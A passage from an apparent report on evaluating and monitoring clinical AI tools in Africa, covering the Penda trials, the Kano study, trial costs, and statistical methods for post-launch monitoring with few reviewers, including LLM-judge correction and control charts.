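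Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those treated by officers with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could also be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians who rated the notes, and helped with the analysis and writing. Random allocation and blind rating limit how much this could have biased the results. But the study's main evidence comes from officers' notes rather than patient outcomes.

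### The randomised trial

The later trial measured patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025, researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had been randomly assigned the tool. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family physicians independently classified each reported event.

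The trial was more independent than the first study, though two of its authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw count was slightly higher with the tool.

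Raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions when the two groups come from different clinics. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures at both clinics but appears to increase them overall:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) |
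| Both | 49 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 35 of 2,000 (1.8%) |

The real trial had imbalances of this kind. Penda's Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while its Pipeline clinic contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The paper doesn't give failure rates by clinic for each group, so this explanation is likely but unproven. The adjustment also keeps one officer with many patients and poor results from dominating the comparison. Splitting the officers at each clinic between the two groups, as in the first study, would have reduced the clinic imbalances.

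The adjusted estimate deserves more weight than the raw one, but it is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher (odds ratio 0.55 to 1.08). That is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, with a best estimate of five fewer. If the same held for all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, there could be anywhere from 5,200 fewer failures to 400 more. This result is not enough to conclude either that the tool works or that it has no effect.

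The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool whose advice officers can ignore. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 36,000 patients, based on the standard formula and the trial's own allowances for clustering and patients lost to follow-up. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at PATH, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, which is in line with the paper's estimate of more than 100,000 for rare events such as deaths.

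The trial may also understate the tool's effect. It began four days after the first study ended, when about half of Penda's officers had just used the tool for eleven weeks. Any of them who ended up in the comparison group could have kept their better habits. Officers in the same clinic could also share what they had learned from the tool.

### Why "no safety signal" is weaker than "safe"

Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in the trial's abstract, but in the discussion they warn that the lack of an observed difference does not show that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. They recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and six deaths), and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. In the analysis comparing the groups, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it had such an event. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but this time the interval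 ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the result is compatible with either a large reduction in the odds of a serious event or almost a doubling.

Even if the reviewers judged every case correctly, finding no serious harm among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,570 (at 95% confidence). At 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 255 seriously harmed patients annually. Reviewers can also trace harm to bad advice more easily than to a green light that stopped an officer from looking further.

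The researchers did not enrol patients who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral, for whom a mistake could be most dangerous. They also lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. A few deaths among those 90 people would barely change the rate of treatment failure, but could change the comparison of deaths, since only six were recorded.

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, had decided that the tool was outside its remit. During the trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data and could recommend stopping the trial if patients came to harm. A regulator that declines to oversee such a tool should find out who will check for harm to patients after the trial ends.

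### Where the benefit may have been lost

Most of the model's advice was good. The expert panel rated 42 red-alert outputs (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and only another 40 neutral. But it considered officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which must have involved advice the panel had rated safe and appropriate. The main problem seems to have been that officers followed good advice only partly or not at all. The 4.2% covers only red alerts, so it leaves out any errors in cases where the model gave a green light.

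Better notes may also have made care seem to improve more than it did, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record without changing the patient's care. The trial found little difference in prescribing. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C in the part of the trial that examined prescribing, 79% received antibiotics without the tool and 76% with it, and correct antibiotic use was similar in both groups.

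Encouragingly, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the 4 cents leaves out software, training and support.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes mean better care, working with 21 community health workers in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The workers had three years of training. For each of 660 patients, a worker wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments and wrote a revised plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The ratings cover only the last 491 visits because of an early software error in the order of the plans.

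The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the tool's advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The doctors who had examined the patients saw much less improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Slightly fewer plans omitted a needed medicine, but the number of tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

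Changes in laboratory testing were also mixed. After seeing the model's comments, workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. They also added 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive, although about 11% of the adults assessed for anaemia had it.

Three academic physicians also reviewed the written notes for 59 patients, whom the researchers picked because the on-site doctor saw a high risk of harm or a large change between the plans. The tool reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, according to the academics' ratings. The on-site doctors' ratings of the same patients showed a reduction of 4 points, which could have been chance. Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site doctors may have known from meeting the patients that more aggressive treatment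 was unlikely to work.

In both Penda studies, physicians also judged decisions by reading notes, so some of the reported improvement may have been in how the notes were written. But the Kano results don't directly test Penda's tool. The workers there weren't treating the patients, and would normally have referred 77% of them to a doctor. The on-site doctors were also an imperfect standard, since they failed to order a test for most of the people with anaemia.

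The Kano study also casts doubt on the idea that a health worker will filter out bad advice. It found that 53% of the model's recommendations would have improved the worker's plan, judged against the doctor's own plan. Among the recommendations workers followed, the figure was 58%, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

### What a trial says about a later model

The trial results appeared in the summer of 2026, about a year after the last patient enrolled. By then, newer models had superseded GPT-4o, so Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

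Some of the findings at Penda have little to do with the model and will still matter if Penda changes models. About 2% of its patients have a treatment failure within two weeks, and its clinics already audit care closely, so there is less room for improvement. The rate of unsafe advice, however, applies only to GPT-4o with Penda's instructions. A newer model would probably give better advice, but it might also raise more alerts, persuade officers more often when it is wrong, or respond too slowly. Penda originally preferred GPT-4o to models that reason for longer because advice that arrives after the officer has explained the treatment is hard to use.

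An office can check a replacement model without repeating the trial by running the same stored notes through both models, having physicians grade the answers blind, and counting the alerts. For a few weeks after the switch, it can track how often officers follow the advice. The researchers plan to publish the notes, outputs and ratings for 2,000 cases within a year of the paper. Penda and its software supplier also offer outsiders a demonstration copy of the system, subject to an agreement, for $700 plus up to $500 a month.

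IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends a similar cycle. An organisation first runs a full evaluation of the product's impact, then uses small randomised comparisons as the product changes, and repeats the full evaluation when the product, users or setting have changed enough. This is sensible as long as somebody decides in advance how much change requires a new full evaluation. Otherwise a vendor could cite the original evaluation indefinitely.

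### When a trial is worth its cost

A trial is wasted on a tool that staff ignore or that gives dangerous advice, and cheaper tests can reveal both problems. In *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, advises funders to match their demands to a product's stage of development and not to ask for impact evaluations too early.

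A trial also adds little when earlier research has shown that the last step benefits people. Treatment for tuberculosis saves lives, so if the X-ray program finds more cases and those patients start treatment, an office doesn't need to count deaths. It is much less certain that fuller clinical notes make patients healthier.

After that, scale matters most. At 4 cents a patient, running the model for all of Penda's visits would cost about $16,000 a year, so a $3 million trial would make no sense for Penda alone. It could make sense for a health ministry planning to use the tool in 20 million visits a year. Suppose training, support and software cost 50 cents a visit, or $10 million a year, and the ministry sees a 30% chance that the tool does no good. On average, a trial that gave the right answer would save $3 million for each year the ministry would otherwise have kept paying for the tool.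 The trial would pay for itself in about a year, even without counting any harm to patients.

Staff time can change this calculation. In the first Penda study, officers with the tool spent a median of 16 minutes on a visit, compared with 13 for those without it. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. A ministry should measure visit length early, because three extra minutes per visit in a crowded clinic could cost far more than the software.

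### Cheaper designs

A ministry can rarely train every clinic at once. In a staggered rollout, it can draw lots to decide which clinics get the tool first, then compare their outcomes with those of the clinics still waiting. If the clinics already record the outcome, this adds little to the cost of the rollout. Without the lottery, officials will probably start with the best-run clinics, which will make the tool look better than it is.

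Randomising whole clinics prevents officers from passing on what they learn to colleagues in the comparison group, but it requires more patients, because those at one clinic tend to have similar results. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients in each group randomised together, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how alike results are within a group. The trial's planners assumed about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.0056. With the same ICC and about 580 patients per clinic, randomising clinics instead of officers would give a design effect of about 4.3. The trial would then have needed nearly three times as many patients, and many more clinics.

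Shadow mode provides a useful comparison during a rollout because it records what the tool would have flagged, but it also raises an ethical problem. Korom and colleagues report that a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the hidden tool had raised several red alerts. Nobody can know whether showing them would have saved the patient. An office that allows shadow mode should have a clinician review the most serious alerts the same day, even if this slightly weakens the comparison.

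The Kano design is another option when a tool seems too risky to use on patients. Each patient serves as their own comparison and a doctor provides the treatment, so a few hundred visits can show whether decisions improve. But it requires a doctor for every patient and can't show whether the tool makes anyone healthier.

For products that keep changing, the Center for Global Development suggests that a deployer keep a small random group without the tool once everyone else has it. The Center also recommends using a single frozen version during an impact evaluation, or at most a few labelled ones.

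Choosing a more common outcome also reduces the sample needed. For patients with high blood pressure, measuring it again after three months would be more informative than waiting for strokes. But convenient outcomes can mislead. In Penda's first study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group got the drugs they wanted. A ministry that judged a tool by how few patients went elsewhere could reward overprescribing.

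Most of these designs have to be in place before launch, since a ministry can't randomly assign clinics to receive the tool once they all have it. The British government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises departments to consult evaluation specialists as early as possible and to set aside resources during planning.

### Who pays for outcome studies

Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) funds evaluations of medical AI in poorer countries. Wellcome's *EVAH* describes a joint commitment of $60 million over three years from Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. J-PAL and the African Population and Health Research Center help run EVAH, and the findings will be free to read.

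EVAH's first call, *Request for Proposals* (2026), closed in April and covered tools that help frontline health workers make decisions. It offered up to $1 million for studies of three to 12 months on how a tool works in practice, and up to $3 million for studies of 12 to 24 months on its effects on health and health services. The lead applicant had to be based in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia, and at least 80% of the money had to go to organisations there. Government agencies could apply, so a ministry could have led a study of a tool it was considering.

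EVAH has enough money for only 20 studies at $3 million each. Its first call let an organisation evaluate its own tool if it had the expertise. A ministry that joins such a project should insist that somebody else collect and analyse the outcomes.

The call excluded tools that patients use directly, such as the maternal health chatbot, and its focus on clinical work left out farming advice and cash transfers. Funders sometimes pay for single studies, as the Gates Foundation did for the Penda trial and, with the World Bank, for the one in Kano. Without such a grant, a county that wants to know whether its chatbot helps pregnant women could introduce it at its clinics in random order, then compare how many women in each area reach a hospital in time.

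## Monitoring a system after launch with few reviewers

If the county introduces its chatbot in random order and finds that more women reach a hospital in time, that result covers one version of the chatbot for perhaps a year. Somebody has to keep checking, but often nobody has planned to. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. Most institutions in the interview study *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* monitored their models ad hoc. One informatics chief at a large academic hospital recalled starting with one check a year because the hospital had done nothing before.

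### A month's work

Suppose the chatbot sends 10,000 answers a month, not counting about 50 answers to emergencies, which a nurse on duty at the county hospital reads the same day. The monitoring team has one engineer and two clinicians, who each spend five hours a week on this work.

| When | Who | Work | Clinician hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Engineer | Check that answers go out on time and that the logs are complete; put ten fixed questions to the chatbot | 0 |
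| Weekly | Engineer | Run the LLM judge, update the charts and draw the samples | 0 |
| Weekly | Clinicians | Grade 50 random answers and 30 on risky topics | 32 |
| Monthly | Clinicians | Back-check: each regrades 20 of the other's answers without seeing the first grade | 4 |
| Monthly | All three | Meet for two hours, decide what to change and write it down | 4 |

These hours assume six minutes per answer, which is realistic only if the scoring guide already exists. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote scoring criteria for a program that turns recorded visits into chart entries, and reported a median of 18 minutes per case.

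The log should let the team reconstruct any answer. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording inputs, outputs, system states and errors on a common clock. For the chatbot, that means the question and answer as sent, the time, the language, the version of the model and its instructions, and any failed attempts. Software often hides failed attempts by retrying automatically. In the program that Shah and colleagues studied, 6.6% of attempts to write a note had at least one error, but retries brought the completion rate to 99.6%. An engineer who sees retries rise can catch a problem before users notice it.

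Simple timings can also reveal faults. *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) describes PROMPTS, a text message service for mothers that the nonprofit Jacaranda Health runs in four African countries. Jacaranda tracks how long enrolment takes, how many people consent, how many messages arrive, how many questions the helpdesk clears, and how fast data moves between its systems. In Ghana, response times rose over a month from under 2 seconds to a peak of 45 seconds, while the usual outage monitors showed nothing wrong. Staff found that about 5% of the 27,000 Ghanaian mothers had no recorded pregnancy status, and the software kept retrying those records, which slowed the service for everyone.

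This is Jacaranda's own account. None of its five measures would detect a wrong answer that was sent quickly. In 2024 the same kind of monitoring showed that some mothers were resending questions because the human helpdesk was slow, so Jacaranda retrained the model to answer more questions directly. Replies got faster, but people then checked fewer answers, so a change like that needs a fresh review of the answers.

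Every measure also needs somebody to act on it, as the handpump trials showed. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the plans in use at Stanford's hospitals, which set out what to measure, when to review it, who must respond and what they must do. The county's plan could fit in one table:

| Signal | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
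| Speed | Replies take over 10 seconds for an hour | Engineer finds the cause that day |
| Dangerous answer | One that both clinicians confirm | Clinicians decide that day whether to send the topic to a nurse |
| Share of answers the judge flags | A week outside the chart's limits | Engineer looks for a version change; clinicians read 30 flagged answers |
| Estimated share of poor answers | Above 10%, even allowing for the margin of error | Programme manager takes it up with the vendor |
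| Fixed test questions | Any new failure on an emergency | Engineer holds back the update |

### What a small sample can miss

If the clinicians read 300 random answers and find none dangerous, up to about 1% of all answers could still be dangerous (at 95% confidence). If 1% were dangerous, the chance of all 300 being safe would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 10,000 answers a month, that could mean up to 100 dangerous answers a month. For other sample sizes with no dangerous answers found, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers reviewed.

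The same reasoning gives the number of reviews the team needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − rate)

| True rate | Dangerous answers in 10,000 | Reviews needed | Time at 200 reviews a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 59 | Under 2 weeks |
| 1.1% | 110 | 271 | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 15 months |

The middle row uses the share of Penda's red-alert outputs that the panel in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues rated unsafe and inappropriate. The row shows how much reading a problem of that size requires, but the share isn't the rate for all of Penda's outputs, let alone for a different chatbot.

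One dangerous answer in 271 also leaves the true rate uncertain, anywhere from about 0.01% to 2%. The team should therefore investigate the answer itself, including what the woman asked and whether similar questions get the same reply, before debating the rate.

### Reading more of the risky answers

Clinicians who review a random sample spend most of their time on questions about diet and appointments. To direct more of that time to risky topics, midwives can list the words that women use for medicines and danger signs in each language, and the engineer can select extra answers to messages that contain those words. Suppose 500 of the month's 10,000 answers are on risky topics. A random sample of 200 would include about 10 of these, and the clinicians would also read 120 answers selected using the word list.

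| | Answers sent | Graded | Dangerous | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky topics | 500 | 130 | 6 | 23 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 190 | 1 | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | 320 | 7 | 73 (0.7%) |

Dividing 7 by 320 would give 2.2%, three times too high, because the team deliberately read more of the worst group. The team has to calculate a separate rate for each group and multiply it by the number of answers in that group.

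The second row also shows why the team needs to keep the random sample. The one dangerous answer found there represents an estimated 50, although the true number could be anywhere from 1 or 2 to about 275. If a woman described heavy bleeding in words that no midwife had put on the list, a team that read only the listed topics would never find her message.

For images, a second program can help choose which cases to review. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a method in which an ensemble of models checks brain-bleed detection software in real time and identifies results that radiologists should trust less. Similarly, a team could run two tuberculosis programs on the same X-rays and send a radiologist the images on which the programs disagree. But if both programs were trained on similar images, they may miss the same cases.

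### Checking clinics with 19 records each

Some faults come from how clinics use a system. At the 14 X-ray clinics, for example, staff might not collect sputum from everyone the program flags. Estimating precisely how often this happens at every clinic would take thousands of records, but a supervisor only needs to know which clinics to visit.

Lot quality assurance sampling uses a small sample to judge whether a site meets a standard. Factories developed it in the 1920s to accept or reject a batch after inspecting a few items, and public health programmes adopted it in the mid-1980s. In a common version, the supervisor draws 19 records at random from each clinic and passes the clinic if at least 13 are correct. The rule separates clinics that do the job properly at least 80% of the time from those that do so 50% of the time or less.

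| Share of flagged patients from whom staff really collect sputum | Chance that the clinic passes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 93% |
| 65% | 48% |
| 50% | 8% |

The rule therefore wrongly fails about 7% of clinics exactly at 80%, and wrongly passes about 8% of those at 50%. Between those levels, a clinic's chance of passing is close to even. If all 14 clinics were at 80%, one would fail on average, so a failure should lead to a visit rather than a penalty.

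Berendes, Adeyemi and colleagues (2012), in *Are Patent Medicine Vendors Effective Agents in Malaria Control?*, used the method on medicine shops in Jigawa state, Nigeria. Each of the state's three districts had nine or ten health facilities, so the team sampled seven per district and visited the shop nearest to each. A district passed a measure if at least five of its seven shops were satisfactory. All three districts failed every measure. For example, only 11 of the 21 shops stocked a recommended first-line malaria drug. The fieldwork took a week. Because the team visited the shops nearest to health facilities, the results may not apply to shops in remote villages, but they were bad enough to justify action without a more exact figure.

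A stricter standard requires checking more records. *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi* evaluated a plan to compare 76 treatment cards at each HIV clinic with the clinic's register. Clinics with fewer than seven mismatches would pass, and only the others would get a full review. The sample was four times as large as one used to distinguish 80% accuracy from 50%, because the health ministry wanted to detect a much smaller gap, between 95% and 85%.

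These error rates assume that the supervisor draws records at random from the whole register. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* examines this assumption. If all nineteen records came from patients whom one nurse saw on one morning, they would mostly reflect how that nurse works.

The method is unsuitable for detecting rare harms. If 1.1% of a system's outputs were dangerous, a sample of 19 records would include a dangerous one only about 19% of the time. Even if 10% were dangerous, the clinic would still pass 99.8% of the time, because the rule allows up to six failures. An engineer or clerk can use the method every three months to check whether staff follow a procedure, but finding dangerous advice requires the clinicians' larger samples.

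### Spotting drift

Performance can also decline gradually, as users, diseases or the model change. A control chart helps a team tell such a decline from ordinary variation. The engineer plots the same measure every week, with a line at its usual level and limits three standard deviations above and below. For a share p in a sample of n, the limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose the judge normally flags 6% of answers and the chatbot sends 2,500 a week. The limits are 4.6% and 7.4%, so a jump to 9% would almost certainly cross the upper limit in the first week. A fall below 4.6% also deserves attention, because the judge may have stopped detecting errors.

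Changes take much longer to show up in charts of human grades. If clinicians grade 200 answers a month and usually find fault with 8%, the control limits are about 2% and 14%. If the underlying rate rose to 11%, the monthly figure would cross the upper limit in only about one month in nine. The team should therefore use the judge's weekly rate to detect changes, and the human grades to find out whether they matter.

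A team that follows several charts needs wide limits to avoid frequent false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, five weekly charts produce less than one false alarm a year by chance. To catch slow changes, the engineer can add a second rule, such as investigating when eight weeks in a row fall on the same side of the usual level. The formula assumes that the measure varies only by chance, but malaria seasons, school holidays and a new clinic all add variation, so the team should check the limits against a few months of real data. It shouldn't recalculate the usual level every month, because the level would then drop along with any slow decline.

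Fixed alert thresholds copied from elsewhere can waste a small team's time. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, written for small and medium-sized companies, gives the example of an alert that goes off whenever accuracy differs between groups by more than 10%. If a team grades 30 answers a month in each of two languages, and true accuracy is 90% in both, a gap of more than 10 percentage points would appear by chance about one month in eight.

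### Correcting an LLM judge with a few human labels

The judge can grade all 10,000 answers, but it makes systematic mistakes. The clinicians' grades are better, but there are only 200 random ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, combines the two:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all outputs + average of (human label − judge's label) in the labelled sample

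A label is 1 for a poor answer and 0 for an acceptable one. Suppose the judge flags 6% of the 10,000 answers, and its verdicts on the 200 labelled answers compare with the clinicians' as follows:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians call it poor | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Clinicians call it acceptable | 2 | 182 | 184 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The judge missed 6 poor answers and wrongly flagged 2 good ones. The average difference is (6 − 2) ÷ 200, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 2% = 8%.

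Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. In the example, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.0396 ÷ 200 + 0.0564 ÷ 10,000) = 2.8 percentage points

The first term is the uncertainty about the judge's mistakes, where 0.0396 is the variance of the differences. The second is the uncertainty in the judge's own rate, where 0.0564 is 0.06 × 0.94. The clinicians' 200 labels alone would also give 8% (16 of 200), but with a margin of about 3.8 points. Without the judge, the clinicians would have to grade about 360 answers to reach a margin of 2.8 points, so the judge saves them about 16 hours.

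Without correction, the judge's results would be misleading here. The estimated rate from its 10,000 verdicts is 6%, plus or minus 0.5 points, and that range excludes the corrected estimate. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against ever running statistical tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In his simulations, the risk of a false finding on numerical scores was often highest when agreement was almost perfect.

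Chen and colleagues also compare the method with an older one, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts the estimate using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It also gives 8% here, but with a margin of error of about 3.9 points, slightly wider than if the judge were ignored.

### When the correction fails

Above all, the labelled answers must be a random sample of the outputs the judge graded. If the clinicians saved time by labelling only answers that the judge flagged, they would find that about 17% of the flags were wrong but would never see the answers it missed. The formula would give 6% − 17%, or minus 11%. A less extreme bias, such as skipping long answers, would produce a wrong figure that looks plausible. The team must also leave the extra answers on risky topics out of the simple formula, unless it weights them as it did before.

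The clinicians' labels must also be right, because the formula moves the judge's rate towards the clinicians' opinion. If neither clinician knows that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, the correction can't reveal that mistake. The monthly back-check detects carelessness and disagreement but not a gap in knowledge that both clinicians share.

The judge has to stay the same as well. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the mix of accepted and rejected examples in a judge's instructions. With mostly accepted examples, the judge passed far more answers than people did, which raised measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one test. An equal tilt towards rejected examples had no such effect. The test used questions about videos, so the size of the effect may differ for health advice, but the direction is worrying because an overgenerous judge hides failures. The team should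 balance the examples and collect new labels whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions.

Old labels can't be used to correct results for new outputs, because an update to the chatbot can change the kinds of errors it makes. Judges' accuracy also differs between languages, so an overall correction isn't reliable for Dholuo alone. If 20 of the 200 labels are for Dholuo outputs, the county can't estimate the rate for Dholuo with any precision.

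Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies the correction automatically and does not report results when there are fewer than 15 human labels. His rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and not worth using if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation in the county's example is about 0.49.

Even a good judge can miss rare dangers. If it agreed with the clinicians on all 200 answers, the formula would give a margin of only about 0.5 points, but the judge could still be missing dangerous answers that make up as much as 1.5% of the total. The method suits common faults, such as incomplete advice.

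### When the vendor changes the system

The team can compare versions directly by running a frozen test set, a fixed collection of cases with agreed answers, before and after every update. The county could start with the 240 questions from its pre-launch test and replace any that the vendor has seen. Each new question needs a scoring guide. At 18 minutes each, guides for 240 new questions would take 72 hours, almost two months of the clinicians' time, so the clinicians should write them before launch.

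The team should first run the old version twice, because the same model can answer the same question differently. A KFF Health News article in Scientific American reports that a Boston hospital team found this when it tested an application for genetic counsellors. If six answers switch between pass and fail without any update, about six of the changes seen after an update may also be noise.

Suppose the old version fails 20 of the 240 questions and the new one fails 17. The new version fixes 10 of the old failures but introduces 7 others, and in one of those 7 it tells a woman with severe bleeding to wait. If that answer recurs when the team repeats the question, the team should hold back the update regardless of the totals. The team should also read every changed answer itself, because an LLM judge may prefer the new version's style.

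Shah and colleagues ran seven versions of their program on the same 823 cases. The first four, which differed in prompts and structure, had median scores of 83% to 84%. The median rose to about 95% when the team switched to newer underlying models. The study comes from the program's vendor, Canvas Medical, but it suggests that changing the underlying model can affect performance more than any changes the deployer makes to prompts or structure. A new model could also make a system worse, so model changes need a full test more than other updates do.

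Vendors don't always announce updates, so the engineer can check for them by submitting the same ten stored images to the X-ray program every morning. If the program normally gives an image the same score each time, a change from 0.58 to 0.61 shows that somebody has altered the system. The chatbot's wording varies from day to day, so its ten daily questions will reveal only large changes, such as a sudden refusal to discuss medicines.

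A fixed set of test questions goes out of date as guidelines and drugs change. The team can add 20 recent questions every three months and keep the old ones for comparison. It should not share either set with the vendor. Several counties could share their test results. Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes a similar arrangement in which health systems pool their monitoring data in registries.

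### Sentinel sites

For many systems, reviewers learn the correct answer late or never, as with the people the X-ray program clears. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) identifies this as a basic obstacle to monitoring medical AI.

A sentinel site is a clinic where the office pays for better data than it could afford to collect at every clinic. Suppose the office chooses 3 of the 14 X-ray clinics, which together see about 12,900 adults a year. Testing a random tenth of the people the program clears would take nearly 900 sputum tests a year. Based on the earlier test's figures, those would find about three missed cases, too few to show a trend. Testing everyone who scored just below the threshold instead would take about 930 tests and find around 15 missed cases. At $10 a test, either plan would cost about $9,000 a year.

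A rise from 15 missed cases to 30 in a year would strongly suggest that the program, the machines or the patients had changed, but a rise to 20 could easily be chance. The office should still test a few people with very low scores, because a fault in an update could make the program miss obvious cases.

The sentinel sites should include a clinic with an old machine and one with a poor connection. Problems may appear last at the best-run clinics, which offices are tempted to choose because they keep good records. Staff at sentinel sites also know they are being watched. The 19-record check at the other clinics can show whether staff there follow the same procedures.

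A team without money for extra tests can monitor a few illnesses for which the records already show whether care was right. Agweyu and colleagues did this for conditions including malaria. Among the patients they examined who received malaria drugs, 6 of 30 with the tool and 7 of 29 without it had tested negative or had not been tested. A clerk can count such cases without judging medical advice, but because the numbers are so small, the team would have to combine counts from many clinics or several months.

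### Offline clinics and missing logs

A clinic that reports no problems may have lost its connection. Its computer should save each record locally, number it and send it when the network returns. The engineer can then see, for example, that records 412 to 460 are missing, and should investigate if a clinic sends nothing for a week. Offline clinics may also miss updates, so each record needs to include the version of the AI system that produced it.

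Vendors often charge by use, which gives the team an independent count of answers to compare with its log. If the vendor bills for 10,000 answers but the log contains only 9,000, the team can calculate how much the missing records could change the share of poor answers. Suppose 8% of the logged answers were poor. The overall rate would be 7.2% if none of the missing answers were poor and 17.2% if all of them were. If the missing answers were twice as likely to be poor, perhaps because connection failures affected both the answers and the log, the rate would be 8.8%. The team should report the range from 7.2% to 17.2% and look for the cause of the missing records, instead of assuming that the missing answers resemble the rest.

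If a clinic is offline for weeks, a supervisor can sample 19 patients from the paper register during a routine visit. Staff also need a written fallback procedure for days when the system doesn't work, and the log should show when they used it. Otherwise, the team may credit or blame the AI for decisions that staff made without it.

### What monitoring costs

Published costs vary widely because they cover different work. Shah and colleagues spent about $25,000 on computing for seven versions, or roughly $3,600 each, plus 919 clinician hours on scoring criteria. They generated ten notes for each case with each version, at about 43 cents per note, including scoring. At that price, the county could run its 240 questions three times for about $310. Short text answers should cost less than notes on whole visits.

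According to Scientific American, Stanford needed 115 staff hours over eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability. *FLARE* (2026) estimates that an AI system that a Canadian health service builds and hosts itself would cost about 15,700 Canadian dollars a month to run. Roughly half of that pays for cloud computing and half for one engineer who maintains, retrains and monitors the model.

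The county's clinicians make 360 gradings a month, as many as its test before launch needed, so the cost is again about $3,300. Having a judge grade all 10,000 answers would add $1,200, at the 12 cents per answer that the best judge cost in the Rwandan study. The judge would save about 160 gradings, worth roughly $1,470, which is only about $270 more than it would cost. If the judge graded a random 2,000 answers instead, it would cost $240 and the margin of error would rise only from 2.8 points to 2.9, but the weekly charts would be less sensitive and the team would find fewer individual errors.

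With the cheaper judge, monitoring costs about $42,500 a year, excluding the engineer's salary. If the chatbot serves 20,000 women a year, that is $2.12 per woman. Jacaranda says its entire service costs about $2.50 per mother to deliver, so a small county could spend nearly as much per woman on monitoring a chatbot as a large programme spends on running one.

The number of labels a team needs depends on the precision it wants and hardly at all on the number of users. A sample of 200 is almost as informative about a million answers as about 10,000. Ten counties of the same size that use the same version could therefore share one team for about 21 cents per woman. They would still need separate samples for languages that only some of them use, and someone in each county with the authority to act on what the team finds.

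## Reporting harm, handling complaints and stopping a system

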